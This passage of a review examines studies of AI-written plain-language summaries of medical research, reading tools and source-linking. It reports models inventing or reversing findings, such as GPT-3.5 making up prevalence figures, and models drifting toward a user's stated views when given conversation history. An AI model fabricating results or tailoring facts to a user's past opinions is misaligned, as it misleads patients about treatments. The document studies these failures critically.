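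People new to a topic preferred the simplest version. On a five-point scale, they rated the science writer's simplest text 1.5 points easier than the paper's own sentences and were 1.2 points more confident that they had understood it. People who knew the topic well gave all three levels similar ratings. August and colleagues did not test comprehension, so these results show only how well people thought they understood the text.

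Simple text may also lead knowledgeable readers to skip sections. Each summary had five, which stayed closed until the reader clicked on them. In the experiment with the science writer, the readers who knew most about a topic skipped 0.68 more sections in the simplest version than in the hardest. With GPT-3's summaries, they skipped 0.9 more. August and colleagues suggest that these readers may have lost interest or felt that the summary talked down to them.

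Across the three experiments, readers skipped the section on the study's limitations most often. It accounted for 25% of skips, compared with 20% if readers had skipped all five sections equally. Its place near the end probably doesn't explain this, because the section on real-world impact came after it.

The evidence on skipping is weaker than the evidence on newcomers. Participants in the science writer's experiment skipped an average of only 0.11 of a section, out of five, and just 26 of their 597 familiarity ratings were in the highest group. The GPT-3 experiment had looser entry requirements, and in 54 of its 573 ratings, people claimed to have written research papers on the topic. That is hard to believe, since nobody in the first experiment claimed this. With GPT-3.5's summaries, people with moderate knowledge skipped the most in the middle version, not the simplest.

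Participants could also tick a box to receive the original paper. In the science writer's experiment, they did so for about 15% of summaries, with little difference between the levels. They did so for 52.5% in the GPT-3 experiment, perhaps because some people ticked the box without much thought, and for between 13% and 19% in the GPT-3.5 experiment. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, newcomers asked for the paper 11 percentage points more often after the simplest version than after the hardest. An easy summary can therefore make some people curious about the original, but in two of the three experiments most didn't ask for it.

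### Dropping details or explaining them

A writer can simplify a difficult detail by leaving it out or by explaining it, and August and colleagues tried both. They gave GPT-3 the whole text and asked it to summarize it for a student in a given school grade, with no limit on what it could omit. They gave GPT-3.5 one sentence at a time. For the simplest version, they told it to use fifth-grade language, define terms and add any background that a complete newcomer would need.

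The researchers then counted how many separate facts from the paper's sentences remained in each simplest version. The last column shows how much easier newcomers found that version than the paper's sentences.

| Author of the simplest version | Average length | Facts kept | Gain in ease for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science writer | 359 words | 48% | 1.49 points |
| GPT-3, free to drop details | 259 words | 42% | 1.64 points |
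| GPT-3.5, explaining each sentence | 1,005 words | 98% | 0.36 points |

The version that explained everything kept almost all the facts, but it was about four times as long as GPT-3's and lost most of the gain in reading ease. This comparison is approximate because each experiment had different participants. August and colleagues recommend the long version only when complete information matters and the reader knows little about the topic.

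A patient probably needs something in between. But neither prompt specified which details mattered most, so GPT-3 chose details without guidance and GPT-3.5 explained them all.

Of GPT-3's 120 passages, 14 contained incorrect information, and five of these reversed a finding. For example, GPT-3 wrote that playing video games can lead to aggressive behaviour when the study had found that it did not. One of the researchers replaced the incorrect passages before anyone else read them, so the ratings don't reflect these errors. The researchers found no factual errors in GPT-3.5's summaries.

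### Summaries that follow a conversation

A model can base a summary on the questions a reader asks. In *ReLay*, 50 American adults without medical training each read summaries of six Cochrane reviews. Cochrane had written the first three summaries. For each of the other three reviews, participants asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions about the abstract, and the model then used the conversation to write a new summary. After each summary, participants answered four multiple-choice questions, each of which could have several correct answers or none.

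Participants scored an average of 9.03 out of 12 with Cochrane's summaries and 9.83 with the personalized ones, a difference of 0.80 points (confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). With the personalized summaries, 27 people scored higher and 13 scored lower. Participants also rated the personalized summaries higher on all nine qualities in the questionnaire. The largest gain was for explaining unfamiliar ideas, from 3.82 to 4.27 out of 5.

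But people who gave higher ratings did not score better on the questions. No correlation between ratings and scores was stronger than 0.08, whereas Guo and colleagues had found at least a weak link.

It is also hard to tell whether personalization caused the improvement. Everyone read Cochrane's summaries first, so they had practised answering the questions before they saw the personalized summaries. The researchers chose this order because talking to a chatbot might teach people skills that would help them understand Cochrane's summaries. They found no steady improvement within either set of three summaries, which suggests that practice doesn't fully explain the result. But the personalized summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398, and participants had already discussed the abstract with the chatbot.

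A more serious problem is that the prompt contained the test questions. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to write a summary from which a careful reader could work out every correct answer, and to avoid anything that would support a wrong one. Cochrane's writers did not have the questions, although the researchers designed them so that Cochrane's summaries would contain the answers. A patient's chatbot has no test questions to work from either. The result may therefore be due less to personalization than to telling the model which points a reader must understand.

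Some conversations with the chatbot seem to have misled people. Five participants lost more than one point. They had averaged 11 out of 12 with Cochrane's summaries, so some of the decline is probably chance, but the researchers found possible causes in the chats. One review reported that efforts to introduce healthy eating and exercise programmes in childcare had little or no effect on children's diet or activity. The chatbot told one participant what such programmes usually include, and the participant then chose answers that contradicted the review. Another participant asked only what terms meant and later missed questions about the treatment's results and side effects.

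The prompt for the summaries did include one useful safeguard. If a reader had asked why something happened and the abstract gave no reason, GPT-5.2 had to say so before offering its own explanation, and label that explanation as inference or general background.

### What a profile costs in accuracy

The researchers also had five models write summaries from readers' profiles, without a conversation. GPT-5.2 scored each summary from 0 to 1 on how well it met the reader's needs and how accurate it was. The researchers did not test whether people understood these summaries. The table shows the scores for GPT-5.2's own summaries.

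| Added to the prompt | Requested explanations included | Reader's questions answered | Faithfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.329 | 0.425 | 0.976 | 0.642 |
| Survey answers | 0.554 | 0.564 | 0.952 | 0.509 |
| Narrative profile | 0.525 | 0.557 | 0.923 | 0.488 |
| Survey answers and one abstract the reader had seen before | 0.505 | 0.533 | 0.947 | 0.530 |
| Survey answers and data from one similar reader | 0.505 | 0.522 | 0.947 | 0.533 |

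The survey answers helped the model predict what readers would want to know. Its summaries included 55% of the explanations readers had requested, up from 33% without the answers, but their faithfulness and factuality fell. Both measures also fell in all four other models when the researchers added a narrative profile.

The decline in faithfulness is fairly small. In a summary with 20 restatements of the abstract, a score of 0.976 means about half an unsupported claim, and 0.923 means about one and a half. With GPT-5.2, the narrative profile did worse than the plain survey answers on every measure in the table. Its only advantage was a slightly closer match to the style and reading level of websites the participants used.

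The factuality scores look much worse, but they measure whether retrieved text supported an explanation, so a score of 0.488 does not mean that half the explanations were false. To check an explanation, the researchers' program retrieved five snippets from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and GPT-5.2 judged whether they supported it. An explanation got no credit if the snippets didn't mention it, even if it was true. Five snippets about strokes, for example, might well not define a placebo as a dummy pill. Even without any personalization the score was only 0.642, and it seems unlikely that a third of GPT-5.2's explanations were wrong.

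The fall in the factuality score from 0.642 to 0.488 is therefore hard to interpret. The model may have made more mistakes when it wrote for a particular person, or it may have used more everyday explanations that research papers rarely contain. Exaggeration could also have contributed. The program treated a claim as a restatement only if the abstract explicitly supported it, and counted claims with "stronger wording" as explanations. A sentence that turned "may reduce" into "reduces" could thus lower the factuality score without changing faithfulness.

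Another difference is that the prompt without personalization included an instruction to use only the content of the abstract, but the prompts with survey answers or a narrative profile did not. Some of the loss could come from this missing instruction. It probably doesn't explain everything, because the prompt with data from a similar reader included the instruction, and its summaries scored about the same as those from survey answers alone. However, that prompt also contained a second abstract, which could have caused other errors.

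### Stereotypes and remembered conversations

The profiles in *ReLay* included details such as education, income and ethnicity, which a model could use to make unfair assumptions. For example, it might tell someone who left school early that the study is probably too complicated for them. GPT-5.2 checked each summary for stereotypes, blame, demeaning language and unsupported assumptions about a person or group.

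The study found reinforced bias most often in summaries by Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download. When Qwen3-4B received a profile as a narrative, 6.5% of its summaries reinforced a bias, compared with none when it received the same information as a list. Mistral-7B's rates were 1.0% with a narrative and 1.5% with a list. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had a rate of 0.7% with a narrative and zero with a list. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 had rates of zero with both. The difference between narrative and list profiles was statistically significant only for Qwen3-4B.

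These percentages are rough. When four medical annotators checked a sample, GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority on only 60% of the summaries, and some pairs of annotators agreed at most 40% of the time. GPT-5.2 also judged its own summaries, so the fact that it found no problems in them is weak evidence of their quality.

Readers may get a personalized summary without asking for one. According to *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all draw on a user's earlier conversations, and developers often turn such features on by default. The researchers tested small, freely available models on general knowledge questions. Adding a user's history to the prompt pulled some answers away from the facts and towards what the user had said before, and longer histories lowered accuracy further. They also had small models play learners who questioned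 a larger model. The learners' answers were 10.5% less accurate on average when the larger model had the user's history.

Sun and colleagues did not test medical summaries or human learners. But if the same thing happens when a chatbot rewrites a paper, a patient who has often complained to it about statins could get a summary of a statin trial that emphasizes the side effects and understates the benefit. The patient would not be able to tell from the summary that another reader would have received a different one.

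## Showing generated text on request, beside the paper

Someone who reads only a summary cannot see what it changed or left out. A reading program can help by keeping the original paper on the screen and adding plain language to one passage at a time, when the reader asks. *Paper Plain* (August, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype that works this way and a test of it with 24 people. Participants found reading much easier than with an ordinary PDF and scored about the same on a comprehension test. But the researchers had already removed faulty generated text, so the study doesn't show whether the design protects readers from errors.

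### What readers struggled with

Before designing anything, August and colleagues watched 12 people without medical or research experience read papers about lupus, an autoimmune disease, or a herniated (slipped) disc. Participants imagined being a patient or carer and thought aloud as they read. Ten of them struggled with unfamiliar terms. One read most of an article before realising that "in vitro" studies don't involve patients, and then thought much less of the treatments it discussed.

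Eleven of the 12 also had trouble knowing what was worth reading. They tended to read from the top down, and several spent a long time on statistics that they later decided were irrelevant. One said they would skip the results next time and go straight to the discussion. Definitions wouldn't have solved this, so the prototype also directs readers to useful passages.

### The four features

The simplest feature is term definitions. The program underlines uncommon medical terms, and clicking one opens a short definition from Wiktionary or a large medical vocabulary. No language model writes these definitions, but they can still be wrong for the context. In one example, a reader clicks on "armamentarium" in a sentence about lupus therapies, where it means the range of available treatments, and gets a definition describing a kind of medical equipment.

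Section gists are short plain-language versions of whole sections. A reader clicks a tab next to a heading to show the gist above the section's text. To make each gist, the researchers joined the first sentence of every paragraph in the section and gave the result to GPT-3. In the prompt, they wrote that a fifth grader had asked what the passage meant. They used only first sentences because GPT-3 tended to copy the text word for word when given the whole section.

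This shortcut limits what a gist can contain. If a paragraph in the invented stroke trial began with the number of strokes and ended with the number of people who fainted, GPT-3 would never receive the second number. Newer models can handle a whole section, so this is a weakness of the prototype and not of gists in general.

The other two features work together. A sidebar lists eight questions a patient might ask about any medical paper. For each question, a separate model searches the paper for words that answer it, and the program marks the passages containing them. When the reader clicks a question, the paper scrolls to a marked passage, and an answer gist, which is GPT-3's plain-language rewrite of the passage, opens below it.

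Some of the questions come from Cochrane's guidance on plain language summaries, and the others from PICO, a scheme doctors use to divide a clinical question into patients, intervention, comparison and outcome. The last column shows how a good system might answer each question for the stroke trial.

| Question in the sidebar | Origin | Answer for the invented stroke trial |
|---|---|---|
| What condition does this paper study? | PICO | High blood pressure |
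| How is the condition usually treated? | PICO | With other drugs that lower blood pressure |
| What did the paper want to find out? | Cochrane | Whether a new pill prevents strokes |
| What did the paper do? | Cochrane | Compared the pill with a placebo for two years |
| What new treatments, if any, did it look into? | PICO | The new pill |
| What did the paper find? | Cochrane | 10 strokes with the pill and 20 with the placebo |
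| Do the findings differ by demographics? | PICO | The trial was too small to tell |
| What are the limitations of the findings? | Cochrane | One participant in ten stopped coming to check-ups |

None of the eight questions is about harms. The fainting could appear under "What did the paper find?", but only if the model selected that passage. Adding a ninth question about side effects would be an easy improvement.

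The answers can also lose the main point of a passage. For a review of lupus treatments, the passage that answered "What did the paper find?" began with the fact that no drug of this type had yet reached the market. GPT-3's answer began with the statement that a drug "is being tested to see if it can help people". A patient could take this less discouraging version to mean that a treatment is on its way.

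### Why the gists stay closed at first

Eight people tried two early versions of the prototype. One participant often checked the gists against the original text, and another hid them to read the parts of the paper they sometimes covered. Participants said they checked the original because a gist was vague or they wanted to confirm what it said.

August and colleagues concluded that generated text should supplement the paper, not replace it. In the final design, gists stay closed until the reader asks for them, so that the paper gets most of the attention. They open as close as possible to the original passage without covering it, which makes the two easy to compare. The program also tells readers that the gists are generated, because of the general risk of errors in generated text rather than anything that happened with the early prototypes.

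The sidebar is an exception because it opens with the paper, showing one or two generated sentences under each question. In an early version, two people overlooked the button that opened it, and one of them wished they had found it sooner. A third person found the sidebar distracting, so readers can close it. This is a sensible compromise, but people may read a generated account of the findings before reading any of the paper.

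### Easier reading with similar test scores

The 24 participants in the main study were freelancers from the website Upwork who had finished college and had no professional medical experience. Each read two papers for ten minutes each, one about experimental lupus drugs and the other about operations for a herniated disc. For each paper, they used a different one of four interfaces: the full prototype, a version with only the questions and answer gists, a version with only section gists and definitions, or an ordinary PDF reader. This gave 12 readings per interface.

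Participants then rated the experience from 1 to 5. The table gives median ratings.

| Interface | Difficulty | Feeling of having understood | Confidence of having found everything relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prototype | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Questions and answer gists only | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ordinary PDF reader | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |

Ratings for the version with only section gists and definitions did not differ significantly from those for the PDF reader, so most of the benefit seems to come from the questions and their answers. Of the 20 people who had the question list at least once, 18 named it the most helpful feature. The version that kept all the generated text closed until a click did not clearly help, but with 12 readings per interface, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

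Each paper also came with seven multiple-choice questions, chosen with help from two physicians. Readers answered an average of 3.67 correctly with the full prototype and 3.50 with the PDF reader. Their scores hardly differed, even though they felt they understood much more with the prototype. August and colleagues suggest that the questions tested specific details while the ratings reflected a general sense of the paper. The easiness effect is another possible explanation.

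The researchers deliberately chose questions that readers couldn't answer from the gists or the sidebar alone. This avoids giving the prototype an unfair advantage, but the test therefore measures little of what people learned from the gists. Someone who believed a false statement in a gist might not have lost any marks.

### What a margin of one question can show

The researchers ran a non-inferiority test to check that the prototype did not make comprehension worse. They counted a loss of less than one correct answer out of seven as acceptable, and the prototype passed.

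Getting one fewer answer right out of seven would be a serious loss. It is a drop of about 14 percentage points, roughly as large as the whole gain from simplifying biomedical passages in Google's comprehension study. A reader who would otherwise get 3.5 answers right would lose more than a quarter of their score.

A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives a 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to this kind of test, of about 0.9 fewer correct answers to about 1.3 more. The prototype is therefore unlikely to have lowered readers' average score by a full question, but it could have lowered it by almost that much or raised it substantially. Devane and colleagues' much larger trial of ChatGPT-assisted summaries could rule out far smaller differences.

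The sidebar may have helped readers find facts. Eight of the 14 comprehension questions had answers in passages that the sidebar pointed to. On the five of these about herniated discs, readers averaged 3.00 correct answers with the sidebar and 2.50 without it. On the three about lupus, the averages were 2.17 and 1.58. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the researchers looked for it only after the main analysis.

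### More time on introductions and conclusions

The sidebar also changed which parts of the paper people read. People without it mostly read from top to bottom, and some rushed to the end when they had a minute left. Those who had the sidebar jumped around, often within the first two minutes. They spent an average of 9 minutes and 9 seconds on pages containing the abstract, introduction, discussion or conclusion, compared with 6 minutes and 49 seconds for people without it.

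These times are probably not exact. The standard deviation for the first figure is 3 minutes and 45 seconds, which is impossible if nobody read for more than ten minutes. The averages may combine two readings for some participants, and a page with part of the discussion on it can also contain results. Still, the scrolling records show the same pattern.

Whether this shift is good for patients depends on what they need. Introductions explain the disease and its usual treatment, and discussions normally cover the study's limitations, which a reader stuck in the methods might never reach. But researchers tend to make their broadest claims in the discussion, while the exact size of a benefit and the number of people harmed are usually in the results. In the stroke trial, someone who read only the introduction and discussion might learn that the pill looks promising but not learn about the fainting.

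### The errors that participants never saw

August and colleagues read every gist before the study. If one contained a clear error or nonsense, they had GPT-3 write it again, up to five times. They did not count the attempts, but they later repeated the process for 15 gists. Thirteen were acceptable the first time, and one took four attempts. The failure rate on the first attempt was therefore about 13%, although with so few gists the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%.

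Some of the rejected gists were badly wrong. One passage described how researchers had assigned 48 patients to two kinds of surgery and when they would measure the patients' pain, but it reported no results. GPT-3 generated a gist in which both treatments had worked well and surgery had worked slightly better than the "nonsurgical treatment", although both were operations. A patient choosing between the two operations could have mistaken this for evidence.

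It is unclear whether participants would have noticed such a mistake. The original passage would have been beside it, but someone who opened the gist because the passage was too hard might not have been able to compare the two. The early testers did check some gists, which is encouraging, but there were few testers and nobody measured how often they caught an error.

The study also did not compare gists that open on request with gists open from the start. Every version with section gists kept them closed at first, and every version with the question list showed it immediately. So the results support giving readers guidance and plain language inside the paper, but not any particular way of displaying them. Newer models invent much less than GPT-3 did, but readers still need the original passage to notice an omission.

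### Asking for a summary or receiving it automatically

*Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025) comes closer to testing these choices. Participants read general non-fiction texts of about 500 words and took a short comprehension test two hours later. In one experiment, 26 people put questions to GPT-4.1 mini, either in a separate chat panel or in a comment attached to the relevant text. Test scores did not differ significantly, but 65% of participants preferred the comments. In a comment, they could select a sentence and ask about "this" without describing it or switching to another part of the screen.

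In another experiment, 30 people either selected passages for the model to summarize or pressed a button to get three summaries at once. Selecting passages took 39 seconds longer and felt like more effort, and again there was no significant difference in test scores. But 77% of participants preferred selecting passages. Some said that it made them read the document, whereas a button that summarized everything would discourage reading. The automatic summaries also tended to cluster near the beginning of the text, while people chose passages from throughout.

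Both experiments were small, so they could have missed a modest effect on comprehension. The texts were suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds, and people who can easily read the original need a summary less. Even the automatic version required a click, so it did not test text that appears by default.

Requiring readers to ask for generated text could also help keep them from accepting its errors. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which several measures, including making people choose what AI help to view, made them less likely to accept wrong suggestions. Most research of this kind has used multiple-choice decisions, which are very different from reading a medical paper.

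### Reading the summary before the source

Showing a summary only on request also affects the order in which people read. If the summary is already open, they will probably read it first, but if they have to ask for it, they may have read some of the original by then. Two experiments suggest that reading order matters, although neither used medical papers.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, each with an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. The researchers varied whether the summaries and the reviews were positive or negative. According to their statistical model, a summary moved people's opinions in its direction by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it first, but only 0.4 when they read it after the reviews. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second.

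Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it affected their opinion more in about 28%. So readers who say they don't rely on generated text may be partly wrong.

People who read the summary first often changed their minds when the reviews contradicted it, which is somewhat reassuring. But customer complaints are easier to understand than medical papers. Readers can use a paper to correct a misleading summary only if they understand the relevant passage, and people who need a summary often won't.

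*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 American adults saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Some pages had an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that emphasized either benefits or harms. The summaries moved attitudes by nearly 0.4 points on a six-point scale, compared with a page that had none. Moving a summary from the middle to the top had a smaller effect, adding 0.15 points if it emphasized benefits and 0.26 if it emphasized harms. Position had no significant effect on what people intended to do.

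A summary lower on the page was therefore still persuasive, even though it added no information to the search results. Participants could not click on the results, so they could not check the summary against a full source. Placing a gist beside the original probably helps mainly by making checking easier, and neither experiment measured that.

These findings are a reason for concern about the open sidebar in Paper Plain. The sidebar could list only the questions at first and show the generated answers after a click. This would keep the guidance while letting readers form their first impression from the paper itself.

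### What labels do

Generated text that appears beside a paper needs a label so that readers know which words are the researchers' and which are a model's. There is only weak evidence that labels also make people more careful.

The most worrying result is that labelling posts as AI-generated made accurate ones less credible and false ones more credible (Lin and Zhang, 2026, *Visible sources and invisible risks*). The study showed 433 people in China eight social media posts about food safety and disease, all written by GPT-4. Four were accurate and four repeated false rumours. Some had a red notice at the top stating that the content was AI-generated. The notice was true in every case, but it did not help readers tell accurate posts from false ones.

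Other studies found different effects. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. About 92% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive or accurate people found the messages. In the experiment *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of British adults rated the same text as less accurate when it had an AI label. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a review of 47 studies of journalism, found mostly no effects on credibility, or effects that depended on the circumstances.

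In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people trusted AI-generated health information more than text from human professionals, regardless of the label. They also trusted text labelled as human-written more than text labelled as AI-generated. An AI label may therefore lower trust a little without removing the advantage of fluent generated prose.

More detail could make labels more useful. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a study in which detailed notices in news articles, explaining how the publisher used AI and who was responsible, led more readers to check the sources. The notices also reduced trust and subscriptions, which gives publishers a reason to avoid them. On a gist, a short notice could name the passage it came from and state whether a person had checked it. Unlike a general warning, this would at least show readers where to look. China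 and the European Union already require labels on some AI-generated content, but a label can meet the legal requirements without helping readers judge the content.

### Reading tools in 2025 and 2026

Several publishers and technology companies now offer generated text with research papers. Most of these tools show the text only when the reader asks for it, but one of the best-known recent examples showed it without being asked.

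In December 2025, the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, began showing AI summaries in its online library. Nelson (2026), in *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?*, explains that the summary appeared by default and that readers had to click a tab to see the authors' abstract. Authors objected, and the abstract soon returned as the default. The AI summary is now in a separate tab, with a clear label and the date it was generated.

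Nelson, who sits on the library's board, calls the original display "a terrible idea" but suspects that authors judge summaries of their own work most harshly. They know the subject well enough to notice small errors and don't need a second abstract, but they might welcome a summary of a paper from another field. Nelson recommends offering versions for different kinds of reader and letting authors edit them. Their corrections would help, but many authors of older papers can't be reached.

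bioRxiv, a website for biology papers that have not yet been through peer review, introduced summaries on request in late 2023. They are in a section called "Automated Services", with versions for general readers and experts, though not for every paper. For one paper that Nelson tried, the general version had 88 words, the expert version 107 and the abstract 219. Nelson, who last studied biology at school, found both versions easier than the abstract but could not tell whether they were good summaries. A patient would be in the same position.

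Elsevier, a large publisher of medical journals, offers an assistant that answers questions about an article. According to its help page, *Generative AI Reading Assistant* (updated in October 2025), the assistant suggests up to three questions for each article and includes references in its answers. Clicking on a reference highlights the supporting text in the paper. The suggested questions are similar to the question list in Paper Plain, except that the assistant shows no answers until the reader asks.

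Research Information's *Wiley launches Atypon AI Suite to enhance research discovery* reports that Wiley's tools include an assistant, AI Companion, and a feature called AI Summaries. Knowledgespeak adds that readers can ask the assistant questions without leaving the paper. Wolters Kluwer (2025) announced "plain-language" summaries for some of its medical journals, aimed at health professionals, researchers and students.

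General reading software works in a similar way. Joshi and Vogel note that Adobe Acrobat can summarize a whole document at the press of a button, and that clicking an answer highlights the relevant part of the text. ReadCube, a program for managing research papers, has a built-in assistant that summarizes articles and simplifies terms.

| Tool | When generated text appears | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
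| ACM Digital Library | By default at first, now on request | In a tab next to the abstract |
| bioRxiv | On request | In a separate section |
| Elsevier's Reading Assistant | On request | In a panel that readers can minimize |
| Wiley's AI Companion | On request | With the paper |
| Wiley's AI Summaries | Unclear | On the publisher's website |
| Wolters Kluwer's summaries | Unclear | On Ovid, its research platform |
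| Adobe Acrobat | On request | In a chat panel |
| ReadCube's assistant | On request | Inside the reading program |
| HeinOnline (law journals) | By default | In search results |
| Google Search | By default | Above other results |

Generated text that appears by default is most common in search results. The law database HeinOnline shows summaries of 200 to 300 words in its results, with a disclaimer and a date, and readers can switch to the matching pages instead. Google often puts an AI summary above its search results. Someone who looks up a treatment may therefore read generated text before they reach any paper, and a careful display inside the paper can't change that first impression.

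Most of the tools for journals are also for researchers and doctors. Readers need a licence for Elsevier's assistant, and a patient is more likely to paste an abstract into an ordinary chatbot, where the original soon scrolls out of view. Elsevier's assistant also uses only the article's text, not its tables, images or supplementary files. Trial reports often list side effects in a table, so a patient who asks about them could get an incomplete answer even though the full list is on the same page.

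## Linking simplified statements to their source passages

When a gist opens beside a paragraph, the reader still has to work out which sentence each statement came from. With provenance links, the reader can click on or hover over a statement in the summary, and the program highlights the passage that should support it. In the main test of such links, readers who had them were far more likely than those who didn't to answer questions correctly when a summary contained errors. But people often ignore links, a link can make a false statement look well supported, and facts missing from the summary have no links.

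### How a program makes the links

The invented abstract of the stroke trial has five sentences. Sentence 1 describes the participants and design, sentence 2 reports the strokes, sentence 3 reports the fainting, sentence 4 gives the conclusion that drug X "may reduce the risk of stroke in this population", and sentence 5 states the need for larger trials.

One way to link a plain version to its source passages is to rewrite one sentence at a time. The program sends the model sentence 1, stores the reply as the plain version of sentence 1 and moves on to sentence 2, so it never has to search for a match. The prompt should also contain the earlier sentences and their rewrites, because a phrase like "this population" in sentence 4 may refer to a group described earlier.

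A program can also number the source sentences and tell the model to put the right number after each statement it writes. This leaves the model free to reorder and condense. But the model generates the numbers too, so they may be wrong. *Search Arena* (2025), which collects people's choices between chatbot answers with web citations, also examines citations that don't support the text. Sometimes the model had invented a connection, cited a loosely related source, or gone slightly beyond what the source said.

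The other option is to match passages to a finished summary. The program splits the summary into claims, compares each claim with every passage in the source and links it to the closest. Counting shared words is a simple way to compare them, but it misses synonyms such as "fainting" and "syncope". The program can instead convert each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings, or have a language model choose the passage. In *LAQuer* (2025), the program looks for supporting words in the source only when the reader highlights a phrase. Matching afterwards works for any summary, even one written by a person, but the closest passage isn't necessarily the one the writer used.

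### What a link can and cannot expose

If a summary ends with "The pill lowers the risk of stroke" and links to sentence 4 of the abstract, the reader sees "may reduce" and "in this population" there. Even a reader without medical knowledge can notice that the summary sounds more certain and more general. A second link, to sentence 1, would show who the population was. The comparison reveals the exaggeration only because the abstract is cautious. If the abstract's conclusion contained spin, the link would seem to confirm the exaggeration.

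A passage can also be on the right topic without supporting the statement. The longer rewrite of the abstract mentions "a new pill, which thins the blood". A program would probably link this to sentence 1, which introduces drug X but contains nothing about blood. Someone checking the links can easily accept this one. In the annotation instructions for *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of links in summaries for analysts, a passage counts as support if it backs "some or all" of the statement. Sentence 1 backs everything except the invented detail, so it would count as support.

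Other statements draw on several passages. "Over two years, half as many people had a stroke on the new pill" takes the two years from sentence 1 and the strokes from sentence 2. If a program showed only the closest match, the reader could not confirm the duration. *LAQuer* therefore requires the linked passages together to contain everything that supports the phrase and nothing else.

Omissions are the hardest problem. The table shows perfect links for the short rewrite of the stroke trial.

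| Sentence in the abstract | Linked words in the short rewrite |
|---|---|
| 1. Participants and design | "compared a new pill with a dummy pill in people with high blood pressure who had never had a stroke"; "Over two years" |
| 2. Strokes in 10 people against 20 | "half as many people had a stroke on the new pill" |
| 3. Fainting in 30 people against 10 | None |
| 4. Drug X may reduce the risk of stroke | "It may help to prevent strokes" |
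| 5. Larger trials needed | None |

A reader could open every link, find every statement supported and never read about the fainting. If the source is a five-sentence abstract, they might notice the fainting in sentence 3 while moving from sentence 2 to sentence 4. In a full paper, it could be in a table several pages from any linked passage.

A program could work in the other direction and mark the source sentences that the summary doesn't cover. For the abstract, it would mark sentence 3. In a full paper, most sentences would have no link, so the program would also have to identify which of them mattered. Sentences about side effects would be a sensible place to start.

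### The TREC PLABA tasks

Rewriting sentence by sentence makes some omissions visible, because every source sentence needs either a plain version or a blank. PLABA (Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts), a pair of tasks at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), uses this approach and has teams test their systems on the same material. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports the results from 2023 and 2024, when 12 teams took part.

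In the main task, each year's teams rewrote 400 abstracts, ten for each of 40 health questions from the public. They could split a long sentence or drop a sentence that a patient wouldn't need, but they couldn't merge sentences. Each rewritten abstract also had to read well as a whole. Human writers rarely dropped a sentence, and the teams that worked sentence by sentence never did.

A linked sentence can still omit details from its source. According to *Adapting Biomedical Abstracts into Plain language using Large Language Models* (2025), the guidelines for the human-written training examples were to leave out statistics such as p-values. A plain version of sentence 2 could therefore omit the confidence interval even though it links to the original.

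In 2023, science-writing experts scored the rewrites on several qualities, and Ondov and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 100. The experts judged simplicity for every sentence of 40 abstracts, but completeness and faithfulness only for the three sentences in each abstract most relevant to the health question. They also scored four sets of human rewrites without knowing which ones people had written. The organizers' own system, which had GPT-3.5 rewrite one sentence at a time, was the best system overall.

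| Quality | GPT-3.5 | Human average | Range of the four human sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 98.7 | 96.2 | 92.7 to 99.2 |
| Faithfulness | 96.6 | 96.3 | 93.2 to 99.2 |
| Simplicity | 91.5 | 93.6 | 89.6 to 97.3 |

These results suggest that GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as the human writers, but not that it was better. The accuracy scores are based on roughly 120 sentences, so one sentence dropping from full marks to none would lower a score by about 0.8 points. The choice of experts made a bigger difference, as the same system's combined score for completeness and faithfulness was 94.9 in an earlier round with different experts and 97.7 in this one.

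Ondov and colleagues conclude that the best systems matched people on accuracy and completeness but not on simplicity or brevity. The gap in simplicity was small, and GPT-3.5 scored higher on it than two of the four human sets. There was no direct comparison of brevity, because the experts didn't score it separately in 2023 and had no human rewrites to score in 2024.

In 2024, the experts scored all 400 abstracts from each system. The table gives four of the 19 entries, starting with the two that had the highest overall scores.

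| System | Accuracy | Completeness | Simplicity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted repeatedly | 93 | 81 | 92 | 88 |
| GPT-4o mini, with writing guidelines | 94 | 86 | 89 | 79 |
| GPT-3.5, with seven examples | 95 | 90 | 79 | 38 |
| BART, trained on Cochrane summaries | 98 | 95 | 49 | 69 |

The most accurate entry came from BART, a much older and smaller model, but it was also one of the least simple, probably because BART changed little of the original text. A system that copied the abstract word for word would get full marks for accuracy and completeness, so those scores mean little unless the text is also easy to read. The winning GPT-4o system produced the simplest and shortest text, but its team had to help match its output to the source sentences by hand.

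A second task in 2024 was to find difficult terms and replace, explain or omit them. The experts scored the new wording between 81 and 96 for accuracy. Systems were much worse at finding the difficult terms, although the two human annotators agreed only moderately on which terms were difficult.

### An invention with a link

A model can invent findings even when it simplifies one sentence at a time. One abstract in the 2023 task was about neck and shoulder pain in Japanese women who had recently given birth. Its second sentence reported only that 308 women had a medical examination a month after delivery. GPT-3.5 rewrote this correctly, then added that 61.4% of the women had such pain and that age and work contributed to it. It had not yet received the results and had made these up.

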